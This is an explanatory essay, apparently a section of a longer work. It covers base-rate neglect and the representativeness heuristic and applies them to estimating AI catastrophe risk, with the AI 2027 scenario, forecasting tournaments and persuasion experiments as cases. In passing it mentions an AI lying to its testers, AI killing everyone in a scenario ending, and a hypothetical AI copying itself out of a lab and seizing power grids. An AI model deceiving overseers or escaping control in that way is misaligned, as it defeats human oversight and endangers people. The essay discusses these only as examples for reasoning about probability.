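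The philosopher James Joyce gave another argument. He proved that, under certain assumptions about how to measure accuracy, for every set of beliefs that breaks the rules of probability there is another that obeys them and is more accurate however the facts turn out. Gigerenzer told Vranas privately that he objected to Kahneman and Tversky taking their standards for single cases for granted, and did not mean that no standards apply to such cases.

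Vranas's reply seems right, and the opposite view would make ordinary life hard to manage. As Kahneman and Tversky observe, people must decide whether to have an operation or go to court based on their beliefs about a single event. But they add that such events "cannot be generally treated as a random sample from some reference population", which makes it harder to insist that anyone judging Tom must begin with enrolment figures.

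The rules that Vranas defends require a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but they do not require the prior odds to equal the ratio of two enrolments. A ranking of nine separate fields cannot break these rules by itself, because any order matches some set of probabilities. To show that a respondent was inconsistent, Kahneman and Tversky would have needed that person's own base rates and likelihood ratios as well as the ranking. Their base rates came from a different group, and they had no likelihood ratios.

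The experiment therefore does not prove that any individual contradicted himself, though it gives strong reason to presume it. The psychology students must have known roughly which fields were large, and they had little faith in projective tests. The answers about Don strengthen that presumption, because the people who gave them clearly used the sizes of the fields only when they had no sketch to read.

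### An explanation or a label?

Gigerenzer also argues that the representativeness heuristic does not explain anything. In the lawyer-engineer study, the resemblance between Jack and an engineer is, in his view, just another name for the probability of the description if Jack is an engineer. On this reading, saying that people judge by resemblance only restates the finding that they use this probability and neglect the base rate. Gigerenzer later compared such explanations to that of the doctor in Molière who says that opium makes people sleepy because of its dormitive (sleep-inducing) properties.

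Gigerenzer also thought the theory too flexible. Psychologists can use representativeness to explain why people give base rates too little weight, and another of Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics, starting from the base rate and adjusting too little, to explain why people give them too much. He wanted a model of the mental steps that would predict when each result will occur.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that nobody needs to define resemblance beforehand, because an experimenter can measure it separately, as they had done for Tom W. That answers the charge of circularity for the Tom W problem, since the rankings by similarity and by likelihood could have differed.

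Measuring resemblance does not meet the demand for a model, though. A correlation of .97 shows that people's probability rankings follow resemblance in this task, but it can't be used to predict that people will neglect base rates when Dick's description comes sixth and not when it comes first. Kahneman and Tversky thought that demanding such predictions was asking too much. They pointed out that psychologists still find the Gestalt principles of perception useful, such as the tendency to group similar shapes, although those principles don't specify how people will see every picture. Gigerenzer accepted that research could begin with measurements, but after 25 years he expected something more precise.

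Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Janek Guerrini and Salvador Mascarenhas offer a rival account, in which people choose the hypothesis that the evidence best supports, meaning the one whose probability it raises most. In Kahneman's worked example, the sketch strongly supports computer science, raising its probability from 3% to 11%, but computer science remains unlikely. Someone who reports support when asked for probability will therefore seem to neglect base rates.

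The sketch of Tom does not distinguish this account from Kahneman and Tversky's, because it is both typical of computer scientists and unusual among people in other fields. The descriptions of Dick and Linda do not distinguish the two accounts either, because Dick's supports neither profession over the other and Linda's supports "feminist bank teller" better than "bank teller".

A fairer test would use evidence that is distinctive without being typical. Suppose 1% of computer science students own the manual for some obscure machine, and almost nobody else does. Owning the manual hardly makes Tom resemble the typical computer science student, but it is excellent evidence that he is one. People should find this evidence persuasive if they judge by support, but less so if they judge by resemblance.

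Support also needs a precise definition. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 3% by 8 percentage points and a probability of 80% by 14. If support means the likelihood ratio, the evidence is equally strong in both cases and base rates are irrelevant. Base rates still affect the answer if support means the rise in percentage points.

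## Judging AI-risk scenarios by how well they fit a story

People who assess the dangers of AI are often in the same position as Kahneman and Tversky's students, because they have a vivid description but must think of the base rate themselves. The description may be of an incident, such as an AI system lying to the engineers testing it, or a scenario about the next ten years. People compare it with a familiar story, such as the one about the machine that turns on its makers, rather than with a stereotype. The base rate is how often comparable developments have ended in disaster. *Narrative fit* is how well the incident or scenario matches the story, and a good fit does not by itself make the disaster probable.

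An incident can be real evidence, as Tom's sketch was. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the incident in futures that end in catastrophe divided by its probability in futures that turn out well. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers would catch a system lying in 90% of the bad futures and 90% of the good ones. The ratio is then 1, and the incident should not change anyone's mind. An incident that would occur in 50% of the bad futures and 10% of the good ones has a ratio of 5, so it is much better evidence of a coming catastrophe even though it is less typical of one.

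A scenario describes one possible future, which nobody has observed, so it is not evidence in this sense. It is more like the statement that Linda is a feminist bank teller than like the sketch of Tom. It may contain good arguments, but a writer's ability to tell a coherent story about a disaster is a poor guide to whether it will happen.

### Science fiction as a reason to believe or to scoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but he has also warned against believing this for bad reasons. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he complained that journalists writing about AI kept bringing up the *Terminator* films. They knew the films were fiction but treated them as a kind of precedent, which he called generalising from fictional evidence. Screenwriters would have written the same films whether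 or not AI was dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the films are almost no evidence either way.

Other people notice the same resemblance to science fiction and conclude there is nothing to worry about. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the "anti-weirdness heuristic" and gives the example of someone who doubts the whole subject because it sounds like "science fiction or doomsday cult material". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article on public debate about risk, has a real example from the *Washington Post*, which quoted critics who thought claims about human extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

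These critics may be right about the risk, but a scenario's resemblance to a religion is no better a guide to its probability than its resemblance to a film. Yudkowsky imagines a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A reviewer could fairly call the book apocalyptic and naive, but estimating the annual probability of an asteroid strike requires astronomy and the historical record.

The long list of failed doomsday prophecies mainly shows that a prediction of doom is poor evidence of doom, since people have made such predictions whether or not there was any danger. The list looks like a stronger argument because it counts past cases, but it is a reason to ignore the next prediction, not to think the world is safer than before that prediction was made. For human extinction, the list can also contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

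### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the representativeness heuristic "favours outcomes that make good stories or good hypotheses", a line quoted in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024). Yudkowsky explains representativeness with the Linda problem, not Tom W, and then applies it to forecasts.

His main example is a study in which Tversky and Kahneman questioned two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension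 alone.

Yudkowsky also describes a study in which business students about to travel to Bangkok offered more for terrorism insurance when it covered less. On average, they would pay $17.19 to insure the flight home, $13.90 to insure both flights and $7.44 to insure the entire trip.

An extra detail can make a story easier to picture, but it can never make the story more probable, because it adds one more thing that has to come true. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, all seven will happen only 48% of the time. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), covering a talk by Yudkowsky, called the argument ridiculous because "Plausible does not mean probable". The two do differ, but Tversky and Kahneman had asked the analysts for probabilities.

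A more serious objection is that representativeness may not cause the mistake. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on errors in probability judgement, people also make it when they bet on unique future events, and an AI catastrophe would be one. The paper rejects representativeness as the explanation because these bets don't involve judging whether a person belongs to a category. But Tversky and Kahneman also used the term for how well an outcome fits the process supposed to produce it, so representativeness could still apply. The arithmetic is the same whichever explanation is right.

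A detailed scenario can still give people a good reason to raise their estimates. Someone who could not see how software might kill anybody may learn of a way it could, and should then consider a catastrophe more probable than before. But he should not consider the detailed scenario more probable than a catastrophe of any kind.

For the same reason, finding a flaw in one scenario does little to show that AI is safe. Yudkowsky points out that humanity could go extinct in many ways, including some that nobody has foreseen, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, researchers assumed that an AI catastrophe had occurred and divided the probability among different kinds. The median answers for the five most widely discussed kinds were between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" got 20%.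 Yudkowsky adds that reassurances can also be too detailed. If humanity's safety depends on a treaty holding, inspectors catching every cheat and a defence being ready in time, then the failure of any one of these puts humanity in danger.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly become superhuman and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. In a summary reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they call it their "best guess" and say that they drew on trends, war games and expert comments. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that it persuades through narrative techniques rather than forecasting. He complains that it merely asserts one of its central premises, that superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution.

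One of the authors, replying to a sceptical post called *My AI predictions for 2027*, wrote that the scenario had been roughly his "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", meaning he had thought there was about a one in five chance that AI would progress at least that fast. The scenario could still be a best guess about how such a future might unfold, but many readers probably thought it was more likely than that. If a story has ten turning points and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has only an 11% chance of happening, even if its author chose the most likely turn every time. Marcus is right that drama can make readers overlook this, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong. The forecast should be judged on the trends and arguments behind it.

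### Which base rate?

To illustrate reasoning by analogy, Kokotajlo gives the example of someone torn between thinking of AI as a technology and thinking of it as a new intelligent species. Suppose that one forecaster compares it with earlier technologies and starts with a 2% probability of catastrophe, while another compares it with the arrival of a more capable species and starts with 20%. Both then learn of an incident that they agree is five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. (All these numbers are invented.)

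| Prior probability | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 to 98 | 10 to 98 | 9% |
| 20% | 20 to 80 | 100 to 80 | 56% |

Both forecasters have used Bayes' rule correctly and neither has neglected the base rate, yet one should now think a catastrophe unlikely and the other should think it more likely than not. The comparison with Tom W is weaker here because the base rate can't be looked up. Anyone who doubted the volunteers' guesses about graduate students could check the enrolment figures, but there is no record of the outcomes of past encounters with superhuman AI. The likelihood ratio is just as hard to check. A psychologist could collect sketches of real students and see how many fit Tom, but nobody has a collection of AI catastrophes in which to look for early signs.

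In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the lack of comparable past events makes estimates of extinction risk from AI useless for government. They contrast AI with car insurance, where the choice of past data might change an estimate of risk by 20%. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Before 2015, forecasters could have compared a Greek exit from the eurozone with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI much further from anything in the past. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but they argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

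If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no reference class, that also undermines confident dismissals of the risk. Someone who says that technologies almost never destroy civilisations has chosen a reference class too, and has to defend it. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, asking whether the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a note that people who want governments to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That reply is about how to make policy and doesn't show that the risk is small.

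Kokotajlo complains that people claim to be using base rates when they are not. Forecasters recommend taking the "outside view", which originally meant predicting from the statistics of similar cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. He guesses that only about 20% of people who use the phrase have a reference class in mind. The rest may be relying on intuition, deferring to a crowd or reacting to weirdness, while benefiting from the good reputation of a method they have not used. He wants them to drop the phrase and say what they are doing. A reviewer on the same forum replied that the distinction is useful, that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a term, and that the slogan had tended to harm conversations.

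Neither Kokotajlo nor Narayanan and Kapoor mention Tom W or representativeness. Their arguments are about what to do when people remember to look for a base rate but cannot agree on one, a problem the psychology students did not have.

### What forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is probably the best attempt to put numbers on the risk. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

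The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the experts' median to about 13% and the superforecasters' to about 2%. Evidence would have to be far stronger than that to make the typical superforecaster expect a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasts on 38 of the tournament's resolved shorter-range questions, including four on AI progress, with what happened.

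| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

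Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A result that had seemed like science fiction, and was given a 2.3% chance, came within three years. These results are still only weak evidence that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk are better. Rapid progress makes powerful AI likely to arrive sooner, but it doesn't show what that AI will do. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green technology. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

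Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen. Expecting the past to continue is usually sensible, but a forecaster who assumed no change would have ruled out the gold medal.

A longer track record would not help much in judging forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one who reported the true probabilities.

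### Experiments on stories about AI

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, suspects that merely asking people about extinction puts the idea into their heads. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined to take part in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers because many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared AI. The median answer to one of the questions, on extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, was 5%.

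*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether reading about catastrophe changes people's views. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe "or be capable of causing" one, so the ratings are not clean estimates of probability. Hoes and Gilardi did not vary how detailed the stories were.

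Experts may be harder to sway. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers one of four readings, including a vivid scenario of the near future and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" barely changed after any of the readings. One participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

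Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 people to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI before and after a Harvard event. At the event, Nate Soares, who wrote a book about the danger with Yudkowsky, gave a short talk and then answered objections. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no control group, and Soares was both its co-author and the speaker. The audience heard arguments as well as a story, so people new to those arguments may have had good reason to change their minds.

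No experiment appears to have tested whether added detail makes people judge an AI catastrophe more probable. A direct test could copy the study of the forecasting analysts. One group would estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and another would estimate the probability that it does so after copying itself out of a laboratory and seizing control of power grids. If the second group gave reliably higher estimates, people would be making a mistake whatever the true risk, so the researchers would not need to settle on a base rate.
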